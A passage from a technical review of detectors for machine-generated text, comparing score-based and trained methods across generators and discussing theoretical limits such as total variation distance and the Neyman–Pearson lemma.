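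When a detector relies on a single score, the generator used to tune it seems to matter very little, unlike the generator it is tested on. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT scored about 68 out of 100 on text from Qwen-Max and 45 on text from GPT-4o, and switching the tuning data from DeepSeek-V3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed each figure by less than one point. Tuning sets only the threshold, so better tuning data cannot fix a score that separates human and AI text poorly. For classifiers with many weights, such as those of Nakajima and Mizuno, the choice of training generator can determine whether the detector works at all.

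A change of domain affects every kind of detector. It is more dangerous than a change of generator for people whose writing is checked, because it can raise the share of human texts that a fixed threshold flags. Many of the reported failures on "unseen" text, and almost all the style-feature results, combine a new domain with a new generator. Little is therefore known about how well style features work when only the generator changes, apart from Nakajima and Mizuno's evidence on word frequencies.

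The newest models in these tests are Muse-Glimmer, the GPT-5.6 family and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The most recent Anthropic model is Claude Opus 4.7. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) included it in a test of chat models prompted to label texts. These detectors averaged 73% accuracy on Claude's texts, the lowest for any generator, and 80% on texts from Llama 3.3 70B, the highest. None of the tests on these 2026 models measured intrinsic dimension.

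Some detectors can still distinguish newer AI-generated text from human writing. The best of the prompted detectors, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 99.2% accuracy across the generators in its test, and Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors caught almost every rewrite by a model version they had been trained on. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT missed most of those same rewrites because their scores did not reflect the evidence of machine authorship that was still in the text.

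## The argument that summary statistics miss the structure of text

Detectors like Binoculars may fail on texts such as the rewritten abstracts because they compress a whole text into one number and lose the structure that would show a machine wrote it. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Text is Non-Stationary*, consider this a general limitation of current detectors, which average over a text and lose track of where its anomalies occur. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, argue more broadly that features extracted by hand from limited data often miss the "intricate patterns and structures" of text, and so generalise poorly across generators.

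The argument has four premises:

1. A detector that sees only a feature can use only the difference between the feature's values on human and machine texts. That difference is never larger than the difference between the texts themselves.
2. Researchers choose features that separate human text from the generators of their day.
3. New training and decoding methods change the values the feature takes.
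4. Human and machine texts still differ in ways the feature ignores, such as order, long-range dependence and combinations of traits.

Premise 1 is a theorem, but the others need evidence.

### How much a feature can separate

The *total variation distance* between the distributions of human and machine text is the largest gap between detection rate and false positive rate that any detector could achieve. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

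A detector that uses only a feature must treat all texts with the same feature value alike, so it has fewer sets to choose from. Its largest possible gap is at most the total variation distance. This is a case of the data processing inequality, under which no computation on a text can make its source easier to identify.

Suppose every passage has four tokens, whose surprisals follow one of three patterns. The last three columns give the share of each writer's passages that follow the pattern in that row.

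| Surprisals | Mean | Variance | Human | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3 | 4 | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| 1, 5, 1, 5 | 3 | 4 | 60% | 10% | 90% |

A detector given the full sequence can flag the first two patterns, which flags 90% of generator A's passages and 40% of human ones. The gap between these rates, 0.5, is the total variation distance. With only the variance, the detector does best by flagging passages with zero variance, which gives a gap of 0.2. With only the mean, which is the cross entropy, it does no better than chance.

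The inequality applies to one generator at a time, so it limits accuracy but does not imply that accuracy falls when the generator changes. A feature that discards nearly all the information in a text could still generalise perfectly if what it keeps always differs in the same way between human and AI text. Variation in sentence length comes somewhat close to this, since it was higher for human writing in all three collections that Pudasaini and colleagues compared, though by varying amounts.

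### Features chosen because they worked

In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) reviewed 73 papers and found that researchers generally validate a feature by how well it separates human from machine text. They almost never report what happens to the feature when the genre, the editorial rules or the writer's training changes.

Features selected this way will probably perform worse on new generators, even if those generators are no more human-like than the old ones. Suppose a feature's separation on a generator is the sum of a part common to all generators and a part specific to that one. If the two parts are independent, normally distributed around zero and vary equally across candidate features, the expected separation on a new generator is half the separation on the first. A feature chosen for a separation of 3 standard deviations has an AUROC of 0.98 on the first generator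 and detects 91% of its texts at a 5% false positive rate. At the separation of 1.5 expected on a new generator, the AUROC is 0.86 and the detection rate is 44%.

Choosing features by how well they perform on one dataset may also favour fragile ones. In their error analysis, Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the features that best separate human from AI text within a dataset are also the most affected by changes in domain, formatting and text length.

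The link between predictive entropy and generated text can depend on when it was studied. In 2008, Lavergne and colleagues proposed high entropy as a sign of fake text. *GLTR* (2019) found low entropy instead and attributed the reversal to better language models. Generated text then had high entropy in DetectGPT's tests and low entropy in Fast-DetectGPT's. Better models cannot explain every reversal, because the generators tested with DetectGPT included GPT-2, which dates from the same year as *GLTR*.

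Even intrinsic dimension, which Tulchinskii and colleagues expected to work for any generator, has given opposite results in different studies. *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT* (2023), which covers texts that switch from a human writer to a model partway through, found that human text mostly had a lower PHD than machine text, the reverse of the original result. The paper suggests that a different sampling strategy might explain the reversal. Another estimate of dimension varied widely between the generators in its dataset, which the paper gives as a possible reason why detectors based on dimension transfer badly.

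### What changes between generators

Temperature, repetition penalties and chat tuning can all move cross entropy in either direction, as earlier sections showed. Kirichenko's experiment shows that rewording a task can also shift detection scores, even when the model stays the same. Four models wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks, each worded in three ways, from a neutral technical specification to a request to avoid typical features of machine text. Kirichenko scored the texts with an index of fixed weights, a classifier trained on the same features, a likelihood-based score and a language model acting as judge. The change in wording made the texts score as less machine-like on the first three measures and more machine-like with the judge.

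The trained classifier's scores moved in the same direction as the fixed index, so learning the weights did not prevent the shift. Removing emphasis markers without changing the wording changed which lines the software counted as headings, which flipped the verdict from a confident "machine" to "human" for every model to which the test applied.

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, tested a much larger feature set on unfamiliar models. They computed 284 linguistic features for texts by 30 models and trained linear classifiers on them. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine text, averaged 0.74 when the classifier was trained and tested on one model family, and 0.62 when it was tested on a family left out of training. The change varied widely between families. For EleutherAI's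 models, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.53, while for OpenAI's it rose from 0.56 to 0.61. Some families have strong quirks of their own, and others are easier to detect with a classifier trained on the other families.

### What an average discards

Reordering a text's surprisals does not change their average. Persistent homology dimension (PHD) likewise treats a text's embeddings as an unordered set of points, so word order affects PHD only by changing the individual embeddings.

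Several studies find that these averages leave out useful information. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) started with the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of surprisal, then added measures of how surprisal changes along the text. The added measures improved accuracy and contributed more in total than the original ones. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that surprisal in machine text tends more strongly than in human text both to spike after predictable tokens and to recover.

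Weng and colleagues compared segments within 200 documents. Statistical properties drifted in 28% of the machine texts and 15% of the human ones, and the shifts between segments were 74% larger in machine text. This appears to conflict with Baidya and colleagues' suggestion that human text varies more in predictability from sentence to sentence, although the two studies measured different things. Weng and colleagues also disclose that an AI system did about 95% of the work and advise readers to treat the findings with caution.

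Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, estimated how well an ideal detector could do using runs of one to six words. Its AUROC rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word runs. This suggests that word order accounts for much of the difference between human and machine text, but some of the rise is likely to be an artefact. The study used 500 human and 500 machine passages per dataset, and few six-word runs recur in a sample that small, so two sets of human passages would probably also look quite different on this measure.

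Combinations of traits also matter. El Attar and colleagues found that vocabulary richness was the only feature group whose removal consistently hurt detection of text from unfamiliar model families. Yet Kirichenko cites work in which AI text had more or less varied vocabulary than human text depending on which human writers it was compared with. Both findings can be true because a classifier with 284 features, unlike a threshold on word variety alone, can combine vocabulary measures with length and other traits.

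The strongest evidence that features discard useful information comes from the rewritten abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors typically caught 99.9% of rewrites by the model version they were trained on. If such a detector flags 1% of human abstracts, the total variation distance between the distributions of human and rewritten abstracts is at least 0.989. Binoculars caught less than a third of the same rewrites at a 1% false positive rate, so its score had lost most of that difference.

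Yet those trained detectors sometimes failed almost completely on other versions. The information that a hand-crafted feature discards can be as specific to a generator as what it keeps, so a detector that recovers the discarded information will not necessarily generalise better.

### The best possible test is also a single number

The strongest objection to the argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let m(x) be the probability that a particular generator writes text x, and h(x) the probability that a human does. At any given false positive rate, no test detects more machine text than one that flags the texts with the highest likelihood ratio, m(x)/h(x). This ratio is a single number, yet it preserves the total variation distance between the two distributions. Reducing a text to one number therefore does not by itself make a detector fail.

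Learned detectors also reduce a text to one number. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), for example, projects a language model's internal representation of a text onto one direction and compares the result with a threshold, citing the same lemma.

*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) shows that several familiar scores resemble this ratio. Nobody knows the true human distribution, so each method needs a substitute for it. According to the paper, Binoculars uses a second language model, and DetectGPT uses the average probability of the rewrites. This helps explain why scores can work so well without training on labelled text. But the numerator should be the generator's own probability, and a detector with a fixed scoring model uses that model's probability instead.

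The ratio changes with the generator. In the three-pattern example, generator A's ratios are 3, 2 and 0.17, in the order of the table's rows, so the alternating pattern 1, 5, 1, 5 is the least suspicious. Generator B's ratios are 0.5, 0.17 and 1.5, so the same pattern is the most suspicious. Scoring with A's ratio gives an AUROC of 0.765 on A's passages but 0.355 on B's, where B's own ratio would give 0.655. On B's passages, A's ratio therefore does worse than the mean, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 for both generators.

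One could instead define m as a mixture of many models, as *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) does. This gives the best test for the mixture, but not for each model in it. An equal mixture of A and B gives ratios of 1.75, 1.08 and 0.83. These rank the patterns in the same order as A's ratios do, so the AUROC on B's passages is still 0.355.

A fixed score can be best for several generators only if their likelihood ratios rank texts in the same order. Binoculars' good results on many chat models suggest that these models' rankings have a lot in common, but its reversal at high temperatures shows that the rankings can differ even between two temperature settings of one model.

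### Fewer parameters and less overfitting

A second objection is that discarding detail may help a detector generalise. *STADEE* (2023) argues that statistics computed with a language model are robust because they leave out local details of meaning that could hinder classification. Binoculars outperforms the older RoBERTa classifier on RAID, which gives this view some support.

El Attar and colleagues compared their linear classifier with Longformer, a pre-trained network that reads whole texts, and with a classifier using *GLTR*'s features, which record how highly a scoring model ranked each token. The "new" tests used four unfamiliar domains and texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

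| Detector | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 284 features | 0.969 | 0.883 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Longformer | 0.985 | 0.892 | 0.907 | 0.703 |
| *GLTR* features | 0.729 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.498 |

On new text, the linear classifier had a much better F1 than Longformer but a slightly lower AUROC. Longformer ranked the texts just as well, so its main problem was a misplaced threshold. The *GLTR* classifier, the simplest of the three, did worst throughout. Having few parameters reduces overfitting but does not add information that the features lack.

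### The limit on every detector

Some machine text may be hard to detect by any method, and that is a separate problem from the weakness of a particular feature. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that depends only on the total variation distance, TV:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof follows from the definition of TV. At any threshold, the detection rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it cannot exceed 1. The area under this upper bound, plotted against the false positive rate, is the right-hand side of the formula.

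| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to become harder because more advanced models should be able to imitate human text more closely. They support this with an experiment on four sizes of GPT-2, in which the total variation distance from human web text shrank as the models grew. Estimating this distance over whole texts is impractical, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups.

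However, the data processing inequality implies that the distance between group sequences is only a lower bound on the distance between the texts, so a fall in the lower bound does not prove that the true distance fell. GPT-2 is also a base model trained to imitate web text, whereas chat tuning has other goals and can make a model's writing more distinctive.

Chakraborty and colleagues reply that the limit applies to one sample, and that a detector often has many. If TV is δ for one sentence, they calculate that an AUROC of ε requires about

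n = (1/δ²) ln[2/(1 − ε)]

independent sentences. With δ = 0.1 and a target of 0.9, that is 300 sentences.

Their calculation is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the best detector always reaches Sadasivan and colleagues' ceiling. For generator A in the example, TV is 0.5 and the ceiling is an AUROC of 0.875, but the best possible detector reaches only 0.765. In general, a given TV guarantees only that the best detector reaches 1/2 + TV/2. If the same derivation uses that guarantee instead of the ceiling, the requirement rises from 300 sentences to about 460. The main conclusion still holds, because any fixed difference becomes detectable with enough independent text.

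Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection requires even more samples when sentences depend on one another, as they do in real text. In their experiments, the AUROC of a simple word-count classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. Collecting more passages suits a social media account with hundreds of posts better than a single student essay.

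These results apply to a detector that knows both the human and the machine distributions. More text does not help a feature that has discarded the difference between them. In the three-pattern example, the mean is 3 however many passages one collects. The general limit also cannot explain Binoculars' failure on the rewritten abstracts, because the trained detectors' success there implies a total variation distance close to 1.

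### Human-like passages in machine text

Wu and colleagues propose, more specifically, that detection is hard because a text written entirely by a machine can contain stretches that a human might equally have written, such as "Thank you for your letter". As evidence, they found sentences that occur in both the human and the machine texts in each of four datasets.

Their theory extends Chakraborty and colleagues' result. If a share α of a machine text's sentences effectively comes from the human distribution, the distance per sentence shrinks from δ to (1 − α)δ. The number of independent sentences needed for detection then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)², so a text that is half human-like needs four times as many. This result applies to the best possible detector, so human-like passages should make detection harder for every method. It is no reason to expect them to hurt hand-crafted features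 more than learned ones.

Their proposed remedy runs a detector on short pieces of a text, removes a limited number that the detector confidently classifies as human, and runs the same detector on the rest. They prove that this can help even if the filter makes mistakes, as long as it removes sufficiently more human-like text than useful machine text. If 20% of the text is human-like and the filter removes only a little, the ratio of human-like to useful machine text removed has to be above roughly 1.5 to 1.

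In the cross-generator test, Wu and colleagues tuned or trained every detector on ChatGPT's texts, then tested it on texts from ChatGPT and five other generators. The table shows the percentage of machine texts each detector caught at a 0.5% false positive rate, without the filter. The last three detectors are trained classifiers.

| Detector | Essays, ChatGPT | Essays, all six | News, ChatGPT | News, all six |
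|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 24 | 18 | 78 | 50 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 4 | 13 | 48 | 40 |
| Binoculars | 92 | 76 | 96 | 72 |
| ChatGPT Detector | 80 | 55 | 98 | 76 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 78 | 70 | 97 | 74 |
| RADAR | 97 | 85 | 100 | 97 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that feature-based methods are generally less effective, and suggest that manually designed features may not capture the complex, human-like side of machine text. The table shows that the best trained detector outperformed the hand-crafted scores. But Binoculars beat two of the three trained detectors on essays, and log-likelihood and Fast-DetectGPT did badly on essays even for ChatGPT, the generator used to tune them, which is a failure of detection rather than generalisation. The essay figures are also noisy. Each test set has about 250 human essays, so a 0.5% false positive rate allows only one false alarm,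 and log-likelihood's detection rate on ChatGPT varied by about 23 percentage points between runs.

The filtering experiments come closer to testing a cause. On essays, filtering raised the ChatGPT Detector's average from 55% to 60%, while removing pieces at random lowered it to 51%. Human-like passages therefore seem to interfere with that detector, but it is a trained detector. The main comparison does not apply the filter to log-likelihood, Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars, and it leaves out intrinsic dimension. Linking the failures of hand-crafted features to hidden human-like passages would require showing that those features mainly miss texts with many such passages, or that filtering the passages out closes the gap with trained detectors.

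## Statistics that keep word order or adapt to the generator

If hand-crafted scores fail on new generators because they ignore word order, adding order information should help, even without training a large detector, and several groups have tried this. Other methods keep the usual averages but correct for a hidden prompt, a mismatch between the scoring model and the generator, or a few extreme tokens.

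### Shuffling the text

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, start from the idea that language models keep neighbouring sentences consistent but do not plan a text as a whole. They expect shuffling to raise the perplexity of machine text more than that of human text. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Shuffle the sentences within each paragraph, leaving the paragraphs in order. If a paragraph has only one sentence, shuffle its words.
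2. Compute the perplexity of the original and of the shuffled text under GPT-Neo, a small open model.
3. Combine the two perplexities in several ways, including their sum, difference and ratio.
4. Compare each combination with two curves fitted in advance, one to human texts of the same genre and one to machine texts. Each combination votes for the curve that makes its value more likely, and the majority wins.

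La Cava and Tagarelli fitted the machine curves to GPT-3's texts in RAID and tested the detector on all eleven RAID models. On average, it missed 3.1% of machine texts and flagged 0.1% of human ones, while Binoculars missed 1.7% and flagged 0.5%. The Binoculars figures are hard to reconcile with those of Dugan and colleagues, who found that Binoculars missed about 17% of RAID's machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. La Cava and Tagarelli also list separate settings for minimising each kind of error, so the 3.1% and 0.1% may come from different versions of their detector.

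The shuffling rule is a bigger problem. Nearly all the human texts in this experiment had a single paragraph, so the rule reordered their sentences but left each one intact. GPT-3's news articles averaged 1.1 sentences per paragraph, so the rule mostly scrambled their words, which disrupts the text far more. The table shows this difference in layout alongside the AUROC of the perplexity ratio for GPT-3, converted from the effect sizes La Cava and Tagarelli report.

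| Genre | Sentences per paragraph, GPT-3 | AUROC of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| News | 1.1 | >0.99 |
| Poetry | 1.2 | 0.94 |
| Recipes | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| Wikipedia | 2.5 | 0.84 |
| Books | 3.1 | 0.86 |
| Reddit | 3.2 | 0.85 |
| Reviews | 3.3 | 0.80 |
| Abstracts | 4.8 | 0.50 |

The ratio works best where GPT-3 wrote the shortest paragraphs, so it may largely be measuring line breaks. The results for human poems also suggest this. About 8% of these poems were a single sentence, so their words were scrambled, and the mean ratio across all human poems was 3.0, while the median was 1.1.

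Abstracts are the fairest test, because the rule shuffled whole sentences in both human and machine text. With GPT-Neo as the scoring model, the ratio was useless on abstracts, but with GPT-2 it had an AUROC of 0.70, so shuffling may have a real but weaker effect. The detector still caught most machine-written abstracts with GPT-Neo, probably because the sum of the two perplexities had an AUROC of 0.96. The sum reflects the low perplexity of machine text, which has little to do with word order.

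### Peaks in entropy

Wang and colleagues measure how sharply predictive entropy rises and falls along a text. They expect people to spread information fairly evenly, and language models to alternate between predictable stretches and points where the text could go in many directions. Their score, the relative peak prominence rate (RelPPR), needs no training:

1. Compute the scoring model's predictive entropy at every token.
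2. Find the peaks, which are tokens with higher entropy than both their neighbours.
3. From each peak, go left until the entropy exceeds the peak or the text begins, and note the lowest value on the way. Do the same to the right. The peak's prominence is its height above the higher of these two low points.
4. Add up the prominences, divide by the number of tokens, and divide again by the average entropy. A high result indicates machine text.

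Suppose five tokens have entropies of 1, 3, 2, 5 and 1. The peak of 3 has a prominence of 1, because the entropy to its right falls only to 2 before rising to 5. The peak of 5 has a prominence of 4. Dividing the total prominence of 5 by the number of tokens and by the average entropy of 2.4 gives a score of 0.42. Sorting the same values into ascending order removes the peaks and reduces the score to 0, but doesn't change the average entropy.

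Wang and colleagues tested RelPPR on text from five chat-tuned open models from 2025 and 2026. They used the small Qwen3.5-2B as the scoring model and withheld the generators' instructions. RelPPR's AUROC averaged 0.87 over seven datasets, compared with 0.81 for average entropy, 0.77 for log-likelihood and 0.60 for Binoculars. RelPPR beat average entropy on every generator, by 0.04 to 0.09.

But most of that performance comes from average entropy. Before the final division, peak prominence had an AUROC of only 0.60. Keeping word order gave a useful but modest improvement of about 0.06 over a simple average.

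RelPPR also does worse than other detectors in some settings. On short biomedical answers of about 33 tokens, its AUROC was 0.56, against 0.70 for average entropy. Wang and colleagues suggest that human text full of technical terms has sharp peaks too. With Falcon-7B as the scoring model, RelPPR's AUROC fell to 0.60 on texts by OLMo-3.1-32B, while Binoculars reached 0.83. The decoding tests covered temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, which excludes the range where likelihood scores reverse.

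The explanation based on human and machine writing habits is also doubtful, because whether machine text has sharper peaks than human text depends on which model does the scoring. For texts generated by OLMo, peak prominence before the final division had an AUROC of 0.58 when Qwen3.5-2B did the scoring and 0.30 when OLMo did.

### Adjusting each token's score to its neighbours

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, keep the existing scores but correct them token by token before averaging. They observed that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores fluctuate most at the start of a text. Their correction, which they call Markov-informed calibration, uses both facts:

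1. Rescale each token's score to a number q between 0 and 1, treated as the probability that the token is machine-written.
2. Move q towards the values of the tokens on either side.
3. Repeat this ten times.
4. Multiply the result for the token at position t by 1/(1 + e^(30−t)), then combine the tokens into one score as the original detector would.

If one weight w governs the influence of every neighbour, and position is ignored, step 2 becomes

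new log-odds = old log-odds + 2w[(2q_left − 1) + (2q_right − 1)],

where the log-odds of q are log[q/(1 − q)]. With w = 0.5, a token at 0.4 between two neighbours at 0.8 moves to 0.69. The full method has four weights, so that human-looking and machine-looking neighbours can have different effects, and it learns them from labelled texts.

Wu and colleagues added this correction to several detectors, trained the weights on text from one generator and tested on text from others. The corrected version did better in 91.4% of 888 comparisons. The comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same texts with different detectors and training generators. The generators are also old, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, and the main scoring model was GPT-2.

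Some gains were nevertheless large. On student essays, with weights trained on the open model GPT4All, the average AUROC of log-likelihood rose only from 0.96 to 0.98, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 52% to 78%. On a harder benchmark, with weights trained on Llama 2, the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.81 and the detection rate from 25% to 31%.

DetectGPT shows how much a detector can depend on the generator used to tune it. On essays by a version of ChatGPT, the uncorrected score had an AUROC of 0.18 after tuning on GPT4All and 0.82 after tuning on that version of ChatGPT. The two figures add up to 1 because tuning only chose whether high or low scores counted as "machine", and the right choice for GPT4All was wrong for ChatGPT. With the correction, tuning on GPT4All gave an AUROC of 0.98.

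The correction can also make detection worse. With the same GPT4All training, it raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80 but lowered its AUROC on essays by Claude from 0.75 to 0.59. Weights trained on XSum, a collection of news articles, transferred badly to scientific abstracts, stories and reviews. Wu and colleagues attribute this to larger jumps between neighbouring scores in XSum, which lead the method to learn a correction that is too weak for smoother texts.

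The neighbour adjustment may not be the main source of the improvement. When Wu and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that most of the gain for log-likelihood and log-rank came from the position weight in step 4. That weight is close to zero at the 20th token and close to one at the 40th, so much of the improvement comes from ignoring roughly the first 30 tokens. The scoring model has the least context at the start of a text, and a hidden prompt should matter most there, so ignoring these tokens may be a simple way to compensate for the missing prompt. The neighbour adjustment contributed more for DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT, which already compare a text with alternatives.

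Wu and colleagues also replaced the four-weight adjustment with a small neural network. The network sometimes did as well as the four-weight version on the generator used for training, but its performance dropped sharply on other generators. Having few weights to fit seems to have been an advantage.

### Transitions between sentences

Park and Kim (2026) argue in *Relational Over-Regularization* that language models restate topics and reuse stock transitions, so some neighbouring sentences are unusually similar. Their basic statistic is the variance of the similarity between consecutive sentences, computed from RoBERTa sentence embeddings. This variance was higher for machine text in all four benchmarks, but the effect sizes correspond to AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.69.

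Their detector, CSFG, therefore uses much more than this variance:

1. Represent each sentence by its RoBERTa embedding and ten style measures, such as comma density and the share of modal verbs.
2. Link every pair of consecutive sentences, and any other pair whose similarity exceeds 0.6.
3. Describe each link by four numbers: the similarity, the distance between the sentences, whether they are consecutive, and the *transition deviation*, which is the similarity minus the average for all pairs in the text.
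4. Pass this network of sentences to a small trained neural network, which lets linked sentences exchange information three times and then labels the text.

The features in steps 2 and 3 are hand-crafted, but the detector as a whole is a trained classifier on top of a frozen encoder. Park and Kim trained it on texts from existing benchmarks and tested it on texts that three newer models wrote by continuing the first 30 tokens of a document. The test sets had equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

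| Generator | Accuracy, CSFG | Machine texts missed, CSFG | Accuracy, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 92% | 15% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 20% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 62% | 56% |

CSFG flagged only 0.66% of the human texts. Log-likelihood had a false positive rate of 68% in the Claude test and 37% in the GPT-5 test, although both used the same human texts, so its threshold must have changed between tests. Without an AUROC, we cannot tell how much of its failure was due to a bad threshold, which makes the log-likelihood figures a poor guide to how well that score can separate human from AI text.

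GPT-5 was difficult to detect because its sentence transitions varied less than those in human text, whereas Gemini's varied more. The average variance was 0.0008 for GPT-5, 0.0011 for human text and 0.0023 for Gemini. The difference between human and generated text also changes sign for cross entropy at high temperatures. Park and Kim report that including GPT-5 in the training data helps but does not fully solve the problem.

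The results do not show that transitions account for CSFG's success on Claude and Gemini. Removing the transition deviation lowered accuracy on familiar generators by just 0.17 percentage points. This test is weak because the network could still work out much of the same information from the similarities. Park and Kim do not report removing the RoBERTa embeddings or repeating the removals on new generators. CoCo, an older graph-based detector that lacks the transition deviation, reached 86% on Claude, 90% on Gemini and the same 69% on GPT-5, though it flagged 18% of human texts.

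CSFG's low false positive rate did not carry over to other kinds of human writing. It flagged 25% of a sample of BBC news articles, a genre in which restating the topic is conventional. Among human texts under 500 characters, it flagged 64% in the Claude test, 71% in the Gemini test and 18% in the GPT-5 test. Each rate is consistent with a set of 83 texts, so either the texts or the detector's threshold differed between tests. Short texts have few sentences, so one similar pair can distort the average the method compares other pairs with.

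### Hidden prompts and unfamiliar generators

Some detectors try to estimate what a model would have written in the same place. DNA-GPT cuts a text in half, has a model continue the first half, and compares the continuations with the real second half. Because the model does not have the original prompt, its continuations stray from what the prompt asked for. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DNA-GPT had an average AUROC of 0.45. LastDE, which treats a text's token probabilities as a time series, had an AUROC of 0.76 in their tests, but a version that adjusts the score using newly generated text had only 0.46.

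A detector could instead guess the prompt from the text and give the guess to the scoring model. For the passage about an astrophysicist capybara, a guess that mentioned capybaras would remove most of the extra surprisal. But the detector could also guess a prompt for a human essay, which would make the essay's words more predictable too. Guessing prompts would therefore help only if it increased the predictability of machine text more than that of human text, and the difference could vary between generators.

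One could also train or adjust the scoring model to imitate the generator. Scoring with the generator itself is the limiting case and shows how much this could help. Wang and colleagues scored text from four generators with small Qwen3.5 models and with the generator itself, without the prompt in either case. Each cell gives the AUROC with the small models, then with the generator. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT also used the generator's base version.

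| Score | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.44 → 0.95 | 0.52 → 0.92 | 0.70 → 0.95 | 0.62 → 0.78 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.42 → 0.93 | 0.52 → 0.91 | 0.69 → 0.47 | 0.60 → 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.79 → 0.87 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| RelPPR | 0.84 → 0.68 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.68 | 0.86 → 0.81 |

A perfectly matched scoring model would fix Binoculars on the OLMo texts, but it would make Fast-DetectGPT worse on Gemma and RelPPR worse on all four generators. Better alignment therefore helps only some scores, and an imperfect imitation may well help less. Training a scoring model to imitate a generator also requires samples from that generator. The resulting model is fitted to that one generator, which is the problem that fixed formulas were supposed to avoid.

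The implicit reward model (IRM) score measures how far chat tuning favours a text by comparing a chat-tuned model with its base version. When computed with small Qwen3.5 models, its AUROC was 0.90 on text from the larger Qwen3.5 and 0.89 on text from Gemma 4, but between 0.66 and 0.70 on text from the OLMo and Mistral models. One developer's chat tuning seems to approximate that of some other developers well, but not all.

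### A few extreme tokens

Li and colleagues' clipping method is the simplest fix. It replaces any surprisal above a chosen limit with that limit before averaging.

In the capybara example, leaving out the prompt raised the word's surprisal from 0.7 to 11.5 nats. In a 20-token text, that increase raises the average by 0.54 nats, more than the 0.47-nat gap between the human and the chat model in the earlier three-token example. Clipping surprisal at 5 nats reduces the rise to 0.22, which leaves about half of that gap. In a 200-token text, the average rises by only 0.05 nats even without clipping, so clipping matters mainly for short texts.

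If the limit is low, clipping also discounts the surprising words that people choose. Clipping cannot correct a reversed sign that comes from ordinary tokens. In the three-token example, no surprisal under the scoring model exceeds 2.3 nats, so with a limit of 5 the base model's text would still look more human than the human writer's.

### Comparisons by other researchers

The results for Luminol-AIDetect, RelPPR, Markov-informed calibration and CSFG all come from their inventors. Later researchers have independently tested older methods that keep word order by using them as baselines, and these methods performed worse than expected from the structural argument.

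LastDE is one such method. Wang and colleagues found that with Qwen3.5-2B as the scoring model, its AUROC was 0.76, slightly below the 0.77 of plain log-likelihood. In their test of nine scoring models on OLMo texts, it averaged 0.75 against 0.72 for log-likelihood. In Park and Kim's tests, LastDE's accuracy was between 50% and 52% on the three new generators, although its false positive rate on the same human texts also varied, from 18.5% to 89%.

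SeqXGPT, a trained detector that processes a text's token probabilities like a waveform, keeps far more of the sequence. Park and Kim retrained it on their own data, where it was 93% accurate on familiar generators but only 57% to 61% on the new ones. Even with access to the whole sequence, it learned patterns specific to its training generators.

Even the ranking of methods changes from one test to another. DNA-GPT performed below chance in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but on the student essays used by Wu and colleagues it had an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for Fast-DetectGPT. The generators, prompts and scoring models differed between the two tests, so a detector's rank in one comparison is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

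RelPPR's improvement over average entropy on all five generators is the best support for the structural explanation, because both use the same entropy values but only RelPPR depends on their order. The improvement is much smaller than the changes from switching the scoring model. GPT-5's unusually even transitions are evidence against the stronger claim that structure separates human from machine text for every generator. A model's training affects how evenly its text moves from one sentence to the next as much as it affects word choice, and a new model can fall on the other side of the human average from earlier models.

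## Detectors trained on labelled text

People who design features by hand have to guess in advance what will separate human from machine text. To build a fine-tuned detector, designers instead collect texts labelled "human" and "machine" and adjust a network until its output matches the labels.

### How fine-tuning works

The usual starting point is an encoder such as RoBERTa-base, a network of 125 million weights that has already learned a good deal about language by filling in missing words. It turns a passage into a list of 768 numbers, h. A new classification layer turns these into a probability that a machine wrote the passage:

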